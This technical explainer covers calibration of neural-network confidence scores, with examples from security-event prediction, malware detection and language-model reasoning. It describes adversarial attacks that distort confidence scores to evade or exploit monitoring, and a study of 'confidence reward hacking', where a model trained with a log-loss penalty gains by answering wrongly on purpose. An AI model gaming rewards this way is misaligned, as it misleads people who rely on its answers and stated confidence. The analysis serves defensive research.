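Whether unfamiliar sequences get high scores has to be tested by experiment. Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network on messages about ten topics, and it was right about such messages 95.5% of the time. With most methods, the predicted distributions were more spread out for messages about other topics, and most spread out for unrelated sentences, as they should be. The results were worse for DNA. The researchers trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the guesses scored at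 0.9 or more were right. That share depends on how many sequences from new bacteria are in the mixture, but it is far below the 90% or more that such scores imply.

### New exploits and patches

A security-event predictor has the same problem whenever its vendor adds a signature for a new exploit. Softmax divides all the probability among the events the network had in training, so the new event gets none and the prediction is wrong whenever it occurs. If a calibrated predictor is right 90% of the time and new events then replace 5% of the outcomes at random, its accuracy drops to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Its scores can stay the same because it computes them before the new event occurs.

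After a new kind of event occurs, it becomes part of the history for the next prediction. The software has to leave it out or replace it with a general marker for unknown items, and either choice hides information from the network. Ovadia and colleagues tested a similar situation with networks that predicted whether people would click on ads. They replaced categories in the data with random new ones at various rates. Over these tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary network had a lower quartile of 0.04 and an upper quartile of 0.14.

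Changes in the data can also make scores too low. If patches make the stream easier to predict, as they probably did for Tiresias in December, accuracy may rise above scores that stay the same.

### Evidence from malware detection

Researchers have followed malware detectors over years of real change, although these detectors classify programs rather than predict events. Barbero and colleagues used 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained a linear classifier, not a neural network, on the apps from 2014 and tested it on each of the following 48 months. In less than a year, it did worse than random guessing.

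They then tested whether setting aside doubtful apps would help. One rule used the classifier's output probability. Another used "credibility", which compares the new app with earlier examples of the class the classifier chose for it. If 2% of known malware fits the malware class at least as badly as the new app does, the app's credibility as malware is 0.02. They tuned the rules to set aside less than 15% of apps in the calibration data. The table gives results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught.

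| Rule | All apps | Apps kept | Apps set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low output probability | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Low credibility | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

When output probabilities were used to choose which apps to keep, the classifier did almost as badly on those apps as on the ones set aside. In another version of the experiment, it did worse on the apps it kept (0.39 against 0.43). An operator who trusted high scores would have gained little or nothing. When credibility was used instead, the classifier's F1 on the kept apps was above 0.8 for two years.

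The F1 of zero in the last column means that the classifier caught none of the malware among the apps set aside by credibility. Barbero and colleagues infer that it would have misclassified every app in that group, which goes too far because harmless apps correctly classified as harmless don't affect F1.

Output probabilities may contain more information than these results suggest. Barbero and colleagues also tested a classifier built from decision trees on Windows malware. They calculated credibility from the output probability itself, and it still worked better than the raw probability. Comparing a score with earlier scores for the same predicted class seems to recover some of the information that a plain threshold misses. In their test on malicious PDF files, which changed little over the five weeks of the data, thresholds on the raw probability worked much better than for Android apps.

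The idea of credibility came from *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017). Their system also beat thresholds on output probabilities, but they simulated drift by joining two collections of apps, which according to Barbero and colleagues made the change more abrupt than natural drift and easier to detect. Researchers still use Transcend for comparison, as in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026).

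These studies measure how well scores pick out errors, not how high the average score stayed. *McNdroid* (2026) comes closer to measuring the average, with data on Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It compares the entropy of predictions for apps whose labels were later revised with the entropy for other apps. The difference was largest in 2016, when entropy was 0.48 for relabelled apps and 0.34 for others in detectors that used the apps' code and other fixed features, and 0.67 and 0.56 in detectors that used their behaviour. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so scores were somewhat lower for the relabelled apps. The figures for later years are less reliable because they cover fewer such apps, and a revised label doesn't necessarily indicate a new kind of malware.

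Developers of current systems do not rely on scores alone. McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia (2025), in *DRMD*, describe modern pipelines as combining a classifier, rejection of doubtful cases, and monthly labelling by experts. According to *CITADEL* (2025), malware often changes abruptly, which limits methods that assume gradual change when choosing which apps to label.

### Does a fall in average confidence warn of falling accuracy?

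A fall in the average score is a useful warning of a problem but a poor measure of how much accuracy has dropped. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was right about 91% of its own test photographs and could not be right about any house number. Its average score was only 15 points lower on the house numbers. Subtracting those 15 points from 91% would give an estimated accuracy of 76%, when the true figure was zero.

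An alarm based on average confidence can also miss a change that makes predictions wrong. Suppose an attack script always sends alerts A, B and C in that order, and a network gives C a score of 0.99 after A and B. If the attacker changes the last step to D, the network still receives A and B and gives C 0.99, but the prediction is wrong every time. Conversely, average confidence can fall with no loss of calibration if the events have become harder to predict.

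Tiresias avoids the problem by tracking its precision directly. A malware detector cannot do this, because somebody must first analyse an app to find out whether it is malware. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled scores

Garg and colleagues developed a better way to estimate accuracy on unlabeled data, called average thresholded confidence. It uses older predictions with known outcomes to find the threshold at which the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new scores below that same threshold.

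Here is an invented example with 1,000 guesses in each set.

| | Older guesses, outcomes known | New guesses, outcomes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.97 | 200 | 350 |
| Score of 0.97 or more | 800 | 650 |
| Accuracy | 80% (measured) | 65% (estimated) |

The threshold is 0.97 because 200 of the older guesses were wrong and 200 scored below 0.97. These need not be the same 200. Perhaps only 120 of the low-scoring guesses were wrong, and the other 80 errors scored higher. The method works as long as the number of right guesses below the threshold stays equal to the number of wrong guesses above it. It does not matter that the scores are too high, because the method uses only whether each score is above or below the threshold.

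Garg and colleagues compared this method with two simpler estimates of accuracy. One is the average score itself. The other is the old accuracy minus the drop in the average score, as in the house-number example. The table shows each estimate's average error in percentage points, before any recalibration.

| Data and change | Average score | Fall in average score | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
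| ImageNet, distorted photographs | 24.6 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted photographs | 16.5 | 13.9 | 4.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural change | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ENTITY-30, unseen subgroups | 44.0 | 36.8 | 17.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to new exploits. Its test photographs belonged to the same broad classes as the training photographs but showed kinds of object that were absent from training. Thresholded confidence was still the best of the three methods, but its error of 18 points would be too large for most purposes. New event types are harder still, because the right answer is not among the options.

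No method can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data under every kind of change. Garg and colleagues proved that any estimate needs an assumption about how the data changed, because the same inputs are compatible with different outcomes. For example, the attack script that replaces C with D leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation on them could detect the attack.

Thresholded confidence also breaks down when nearly all scores are the same. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 older guesses are wrong, and the software shows 970 of the scores as 1.00 and 30 as something lower. The threshold should have 100 scores below it, to match the 100 wrong guesses, but a threshold of 1.00 has only 30 below it and any higher threshold has all 1,000. The estimated accuracy on the older guesses is therefore either 97% or 0%, although the measured accuracy is 90%. If the threshold is set at 1.00 and 45 of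 1,000 new guesses score below it, the resulting accuracy estimate of 95.5% is practically meaningless.

More decimal places can help if the network still distinguishes between the guesses. Even when the computer rounds the scores to exactly 1, the logits still differ, so an operator can store the gap between them and set the threshold on that gap instead. This restores the order of the guesses, but it doesn't help if the network's largest gaps belong to wrong guesses as often as to right ones.

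### Attacks that give wrong guesses high scores

Unlike natural changes in the data, an attack can target the inputs that a network handles worst. Researchers have mostly studied this with images, where tiny changes to many pixels can alter the network's guess without being obvious to a person. When Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test photographs in this way, the average confidence score was 1.00, compared with 0.95 for unaltered photographs. Using the score to tell unaltered photographs from altered ones gave an AUROC of 0.03, which means that the altered photograph had the higher score in about 97% of pairs containing one of each. Trusting high scores would therefore have favoured the altered photographs.

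The training with noise described earlier lowered the average score on altered photographs to 0.63 and raised the AUROC to 0.51, which is about the level of chance. It worked better on house numbers, where the average score was 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.78. The researchers had not included altered photographs in the training, so the partial improvement on them was a side effect.

### Attacks that change the scores but not the guesses

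An attacker can also distort the scores without changing any guesses. Accuracy then stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't detect the attack. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four versions of this attack on image networks. These are the results for a 50-layer network with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Average score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.05 |
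| Raise all scores | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Lower all scores | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Lower scores of right guesses, raise scores of wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.61 |

An attacker who raises all the scores does limited damage to calibration because the scores were already high. If every score were 1, the ECE would equal the error rate, here 0.12. The operator would still lose whatever warning the remaining low scores gave. An attacker who lowers the scores can move them much further, and could also swamp a team of analysts if the system sends them every guess below a threshold.

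The last attack in the table is the most harmful in theory. With K classes and accuracy a, it aims to give each right guess the lowest possible score, 1/K, and each wrong guess a score of 1. The ECE would then be

a × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 − a/K

or 0.99 for this network. The actual attack reached 0.61 because the researchers limited the number of attempts. On German traffic signs, where the same type of network was right 97% of the time, it raised the ECE from 0.02 to 0.42.

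Attacks that change only the confidence score were harder to detect than ordinary attacks, which change the model's guess. One detector had an AUROC of 1.00 when separating normal CIFAR-100 images from images altered to change the guess. Its AUROC was 0.71 for images altered only to lower the score and 0.52 for images altered only to raise it.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested several defences against the last attack in the table. The results are again for the 50-layer network on CIFAR-100.

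| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Standard recalibration | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Training on altered images | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| AAA, which adjusts the network's outputs to mislead attackers | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Compression scaling | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Recalibration gave no protection, and training on altered images lowered accuracy by nine points. Compression scaling, which the researchers designed as a defence, had the lowest ECE after the attack in most of their tests. It raises low scores into a narrow high range. The reasoning is that a good classifier is usually right, so a low score may result from an attack. This brings the average score back towards the accuracy, but by design it also produces the skew towards high scores that makes them hard to use.

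*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) concludes that defences designed to protect a network's guesses do not sufficiently protect its calibration. It points out that an attacker might distort the confidence scores because someone is monitoring them. If operators shut a system down whenever its measured calibration gets worse, an attacker can force a shutdown by distorting the scores, without causing any wrong guesses.

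These effect sizes apply to images and probably do not transfer to security events. An attacker can change a pixel by a fraction of a shade but can only add, omit or reorder whole alerts, and each change to the alerts must also serve the attack. However, alerts record what attackers do, so an attacker can choose part of the input without special access.

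## Can overconfident scores be corrected?

A few hundred past predictions with known outcomes are usually enough to lower overconfident scores until they match the predictor's accuracy. This correction hardly changes how well the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones, and it can fail on other data or another model. Better separation requires new information, which can come from different training or from running the predictor several times.

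### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence score, and a T below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the guess never changes. To find T, one tries different values on held-out data, which the network has not trained on, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Training data is unsuitable because, if the network gets every training example right, lowering T always lowers the loss.

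Suppose the network produces the logits from the four-event example (3.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0) in 100 held-out cases, and the login follows in 64 of them, the directory traversal in 15, the Struts exploit in 12 and the WordPress download in 9.

| T | Score of the login | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

At the best temperature, about 2, the score matches the share of cases in which the login followed, 64%. A real network produces different logits in every case, but the same temperature is applied to all of them. This works well if training has inflated all the logits by a similar factor.

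### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, a method from 1999, has two adjustable numbers. If z is the logit of the score s, which is ln(s/(1 − s)), the corrected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all up or down. Ma and colleagues fitted this formula to the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to "True" when they asked it about its own answers. On GSMHard problems, they got a = 0.57 and b = −1.74, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.71. On the easier GSM8K problems, the values were a = 0.53 and b = 0.48, which turns 0.99 into 0.95.

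Isotonic regression corrects scores with a step function instead of an assumed formula. It chooses the function that fits the outcomes with the least squared error among all those that never decrease as the score rises. Suppose 7 of 10 guesses scored 0.90 are right, 6 of 10 scored 0.95, and 9 of 10 scored 0.99. The guesses scored 0.95 are right less often than those scored 0.90, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a score of 0.65. The guesses scored 0.99 get 0.90.

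Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for calibration in 2017 and compared it with older methods. These are some of their ECEs, in percent.

| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 |
| 40-layer DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 10.37 | 1.18 | 4.51 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 |
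| Text network, 20 news topics | 8.02 | 4.11 | 5.52 |
| Text network, Reuters news | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

Fitting a single number removed more than 90% of the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100. On the Reuters articles, where the scores were already good, both corrections made them slightly worse. More flexible corrections can make scores much worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces the logits with adjustable weighted sums of all the logits, needs about 10,000 numbers for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them, and the ResNet's ECE rose to 25.49%.

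### Why the order of the scores matters

Predictor B, an invented example, scores 9,000 guesses at 0.99, but only 84.3% of them are right. Isotonic regression with plenty of data would change 0.99 to 0.843, 0.80 to 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.50, and would leave 0.40 alone. B would then be calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would still be 0.59 because the order of the scores would not change.

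Low scores are also as rare as before, with 2% of guesses below 0.5. None of B's guesses now scores above 0.843, so software that acts only on scores above 0.95 would never act. This is correct, because no group of B's guesses selected by score is 99% reliable. Predictor A is equally accurate, but its scores can be used to select 4,000 guesses that are 99% reliable. No function of B's scores could separate these guesses from B's errors, because B gave many of those errors the same score of 0.99.

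The same argument applies to every correction that replaces scores with other scores and keeps their order. Isotonic regression can raise the AUROC a little by merging groups that were in the wrong order, but it can't create a distinction that wasn't in the scores. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to keep the order only when there are two options. With more, the new score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. At T = 2, a guess at 0.90 with ten rivals at 0.01 each drops to 0.49, while a guess at 0.89 with a single rival at 0.11 drops only to 0.74. This reverses the order of the two guesses, but the new order isn't necessarily better.

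### Can recalibration rescue polarized scores?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a language model's scores can be corrected once they have collapsed near one. Müller and colleagues argue that a polarized model has lost all ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that no later correction can recover the lost information. Ma and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the average probability of the answer tokens, which was close to one for nearly every answer, and the ECE fell sharply, for example from 0.298 to 0.077 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSMHard.

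Replacing every score with the average accuracy would lower the ECE, so a lower ECE is not enough to show that a correction worked. The Brier score (here the version from 0 to 1) is a better test. If a fraction a of the answers is right and every answer gets the score a, the Brier score is a(1 − a). Corrected scores must have a lower Brier score than this to be more useful than the average accuracy.

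| Model and problems | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.134 | 0.145 |

For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the corrected scores do no better than a constant score equal to the model's accuracy on the test problems. Nobody knows that accuracy beforehand, so the constant has a small advantage, but a constant that was off by 0.077 would still get a Brier score of 0.216, almost the same as the corrected scores. The large fall in ECE therefore fits Müller and colleagues' claim. Isotonic regression seems to have learned little more than how often the model is right.

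Llama's corrected scores do beat the constant, so its raw scores contained some information even though they were also far too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning and used the average probability of its answer tokens as a confidence score. The ECE was 0.36, but the AUROC was 0.72, the highest of the methods they compared on those questions. Recalibration could make such scores quite useful.

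The two studies are therefore compatible. High scores can still differ in the third or fourth decimal place, and recalibration works if those differences are related to correctness.

### Corrections that fail on other problems or models

Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were often sufficient to improve calibration substantially. Harder problems needed fewer examples, because a correction for overconfidence has to learn from errors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct would get about 15 of 50 random GSMHard problems wrong, but only about three of 50 from GSM8K.

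They also fitted corrections on one set of problems or one model and applied them unchanged to another. In the table, "Llama" is Llama 3.1 8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
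| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |

A correction fitted to easy problems (GSM8K) helped on hard ones (GSMHard), but not nearly enough. When the correction was fitted to the hard problems and applied to the easy ones, three of the four results were worse than with no correction. This would be expected if the raw scores are near one on both sets, because the correction would then mostly replace them with the accuracy on the problems it was fitted to. Llama gets 35% of the GSMHard problems right and 82% of the GSM8K problems, so a correction fitted to GSMHard would make its scores on GSM8K much too low.

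The high ECE in the last row has a different cause. It is 0.824, the same as Llama's accuracy, which happens when practically every score is zero. Qwen needed a temperature of 3.90 on GSM8K, but Llama needed only 1.82. Suppose Llama's leading token is 25 logits ahead of each of 100,000 other tokens. Its probability is 0.90 at T = 1.82 but 0.006 at T = 3.90, where the other tokens, though individually unlikely, together have nearly all the probability.

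A security-event predictor could have similar trouble even if the model doesn't change. Tiresias's precision was 19 points higher on 8 February than on 16 November. If its scores stayed the same, a correction fitted on data from 16 November would make them 19 points too low on average on 8 February.

### Changing the training loss

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing changes the targets of log loss, which are normally 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With K classes and a smoothing strength ε, the target becomes 1 − ε + ε/K for the right class and ε/K for each of the others. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, these are 0.955 and 0.005. The loss is then lowest when the right class's logit is ln(0.955/0.005), or about 5.3, higher than each of the others, so training no longer pushes the logits apart without limit.

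Focal loss, which Mukhoti and colleagues used in the image experiments described earlier, multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the right class becomes more probable:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.9, so examples that the network already predicts well contribute little to training.

Label smoothing and focal loss both favor scores below the true probability of a likely event. For an event that follows 70% of the time and has one alternative, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.70 with log loss, 0.68 with label smoothing at ε = 0.1, and about 0.62 with focal loss at γ = 1. Both methods improve calibration when this reduction offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting, so the right ε or γ depends on the data.

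Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that these methods make scores harder to recalibrate. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller network on news articles, and measured the ECE (in percent) before and after temperature scaling.

| Data | Log loss: before → after | Label smoothing: before → after | Focal loss: before → after |
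|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| News articles | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Ordinary log loss started worst on every dataset and finished best, although its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. Focal loss also lowered accuracy, by 14 percentage points on the news articles.

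To find out why, the researchers recorded when the network learned each training image for good. Images learned late are usually the hard ones. With log loss, the largest logits covered a wide range and tended to be higher for images learned early than for those learned late. Label smoothing squeezed the logits of both groups into a narrow band, leaving less information about which images were hard. The researchers then tried an inverse focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples the network is already confident about. This made the raw scores even more overconfident in most cases, but after temperature scaling they were better calibrated than with log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

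The comparison is a little unfair to label smoothing and focal loss, because the researchers tuned each method's strength to give the lowest ECE before recalibration, and a weaker setting might have done better afterwards. ECE also measures lost information only indirectly. The experiment by Singh and colleagues mentioned near the beginning, in which softened labels lowered the AUROC, is more direct evidence. An overconfident network may therefore be the better starting point for someone who can recalibrate it later.

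### Ensembles and dropout

Averaging the probabilities of several networks, called an ensemble, worked best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs. It can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because disagreement between the networks provides information that no single network's score contains. But it requires training and running all of the networks, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

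Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by switching off random parts of it on each run. Ma and colleagues had a model write a solution normally, then kept the text fixed and recalculated the probabilities of the answer tokens several times with dropout on. The score is

1 − (entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the single distributions)

with negative values set to zero. If every run gives the answer 42 a probability of 1, both entropies are zero and the score is 1. If half the runs are certain of 42 and half of 36, the averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the score is 0.31. About five runs were enough for a stable result.

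On GSMHard, this method had a lower ECE than the raw answer-token probabilities for all five models. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.64. But for four of the five models, the Brier score was worse than it would have been if every answer had received the same score, equal to the model's accuracy. The method also required 100 labelled examples to choose the dropout rate for each model and set of problems. In one case, raising the rate from 10% to 15% increased the ECE from 0.16 to 0.51. Tuning the rate on labelled problems is a kind of recalibration, and it may account for much of the improvement.

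### Answer consistency

Confidence can also be measured without altering the language model, by sampling several responses and calculating the share that reach the same answer. This share, called answer consistency, depends on many lines of reasoning, while the probability of the final token depends on just one.

Müller and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and used follow-up prompts to extract the answers. They tested four kinds of score on long responses: written percentages, P(True), claim-conditioned probability and answer consistency. Only answer consistency was well calibrated, and this held across model families and for both easy and hard questions. The sampled answers varied more on the hardest science questions, as they should when a model is right less often.

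Ten samples give only a rough estimate. Even if all ten agree, the model might reach that answer only 74% of the time, since at that rate all ten samples would still give it about 5% of the time. Sampling also takes considerable compute. Ten responses to a graduate-level science question take about 24,000 tokens on average. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately, which required 40 responses per question.

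The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model misreads a problem in the same way in all ten attempts, the wrong answer gets a score of 1. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this was common in their tests, but GPT-4's poorly calibrated consistency scores on TruthfulQA, described earlier, suggest that it is common for popular misconceptions. Müller and colleagues also warn that a question may have several valid readings, and that the software that groups the answers may treat two wordings of one answer as different.

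Sampling would not help a predictor like Tiresias, which computes the probability of the next event in a single step. The share of the most common event among ten draws from its distribution would only be a noisy estimate of the confidence score.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for right answers only, so the confidence it states makes no difference to the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

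reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Whether a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong depends on the penalty. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This reward can be negative, so the model can do better with a deliberately wrong answer and a confidence of 0, which earns 0 under either penalty.

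| Probability of being right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log-loss penalty, the model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on some questions in real datasets. They prove that the rewards that prevent it are the ones that make honest confidence the best policy and never score a right answer below a wrong one with the same confidence. The log-loss version breaks the second condition at confidences below 0.27.

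Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to grade answers against a confidence target t, penalizing errors by t/(1 − t). Suppose a model that states confidence c answers when the target is below c and declines otherwise. Averaging its grades over all targets, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

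Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six other sets of questions.

| Confidence score | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
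|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| From a second model trained to detect errors | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was similar with (62.1%) and without (63.0%) the Brier penalty. Without the penalty, the ECE equaled the error rate and the AUROC was at chance, so the model must have claimed near certainty almost every time. With the penalty, its stated confidence became informative, and its Brier score of 0.21 was better than the 0.235 a constant confidence would get. The model lost much of its calibration on unfamiliar questions but kept most of its discrimination. *RL-ARC*, from October 2026, extends this approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning (*RL-ARC*, 2026).

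*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses answer consistency instead of stated confidence, partly because a model often states different percentages for the same answer. The method trains the model so that consistency becomes a better guide to whether an answer is right. It samples eight responses to each question and adds a second reward to the usual one for right answers. For a right response, the second reward is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and for a wrong response, it is the share that disagree. This discourages repeated errors, which answer consistency cannot detect. If four responses give the same wrong answer, each receives a second reward of 4/7, or about 0.57. If they give four different wrong answers, each receives 1.

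Eight different wrong answers would earn the maximum from this second reward, and when the researchers trained with it alone, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%.

At test time, they sampled 16 responses, grouped them by meaning and used *e*^(−*H*) as the confidence score, where *H* is the entropy of the groups. The score is 1 if all responses agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered HotpotQA questions from memory.

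| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.19 | 0.295 | 0.705 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.31 | 0.257 | 0.809 |
| Reward with Brier penalty (stated confidence) | 0.28 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Reward for right answers and agreement | 0.27 | 0.098 | 0.913 |

Yu and colleagues report that the Brier penalty lowered the average ECE but also lowered the AUROC compared with the original model. They suggest that stated confidence drifts towards a constant near the average accuracy. But the original model's AUROC comes from 16 samples, while the trained model's comes from a percentage it writes once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of changing the type of score. Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training and found a higher AUROC after training.

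The agreement reward also helped, though less, on three sets of questions the model had not trained on. On one set, questions people had typed into a search engine, Llama's ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.157 and its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The method still needs many samples per question, but after this training eight were nearly as good as 16, probably because the right answers had become so consistent.

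## What can an operator do with scores that cluster near one?

An operator can still use scores that cluster near one to decide which guesses to act on, provided that wrong guesses tend to score a little lower than right ones and the operator sets the threshold from past outcomes. If right and wrong guesses have the same distribution of scores, no threshold helps. An operator can also flag events that the predictor gave a low probability, but when attacks are rare, most of these flags are false alarms.

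### The cost of acting and the cost of holding back

Suppose a wrong action costs L, holding back costs r, and a right action costs nothing. If a guess has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) · L on average. Acting is cheaper than holding back when

(1 − p) · L < r, which means p > 1 − r/L

This is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If wrongly blocking a connection costs 100 and an analyst's check costs 5, the system should block only when the guess is more than 95% likely to be right.

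The rule uses the true probability, but the operator has only the score, which need not be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An inaccurate score does harm only if it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. When an overconfident predictor's scores cluster near one, this can happen to thousands of guesses at once.

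The invented predictors A and B from earlier, for example, are both right 81.2% of the time. A is calibrated, but B gives a score of 0.99 to 9,000 of its 10,000 guesses and is right on only 84.3% of those. The table applies the threshold of 0.95 and the costs above, assuming that the analyst's checks catch every error.

| Policy for 10,000 guesses | Wrong actions | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
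| Act on A's guesses above 0.95 | 40 | 6,000 | 34,000 |
| Act on B's guesses above 0.95 | 1,410 | 1,000 | 146,000 |
| Check every guess | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Compared with checking every guess, the rule cuts the cost by about a third with A but nearly triples it with B. If the operator recalibrated B, none of its scores would exceed 0.95, and the cost would be 50,000, the same as for checking every guess.

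*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probabilities Chow's rule requires are difficult to estimate, especially with deep networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is not the best choice when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A security team could set a separate threshold for each kind of event. If predictions of a rare exploit that score 0.99 are right only half the time, the system can leave them to an analyst and still act on common events with the same score.

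### Error rate against coverage

Operators often cannot say how many hours of an analyst's time an hour of lost service is worth. They can instead set the highest error rate they will accept and act on as many guesses as possible within that limit, or set the coverage, the share of guesses to act on, and make as few errors as possible. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, recommends fixing the coverage when only a few analysts are available for the remaining cases. Fixing the error rate suits critical decisions, but it may leave very few guesses to act on.

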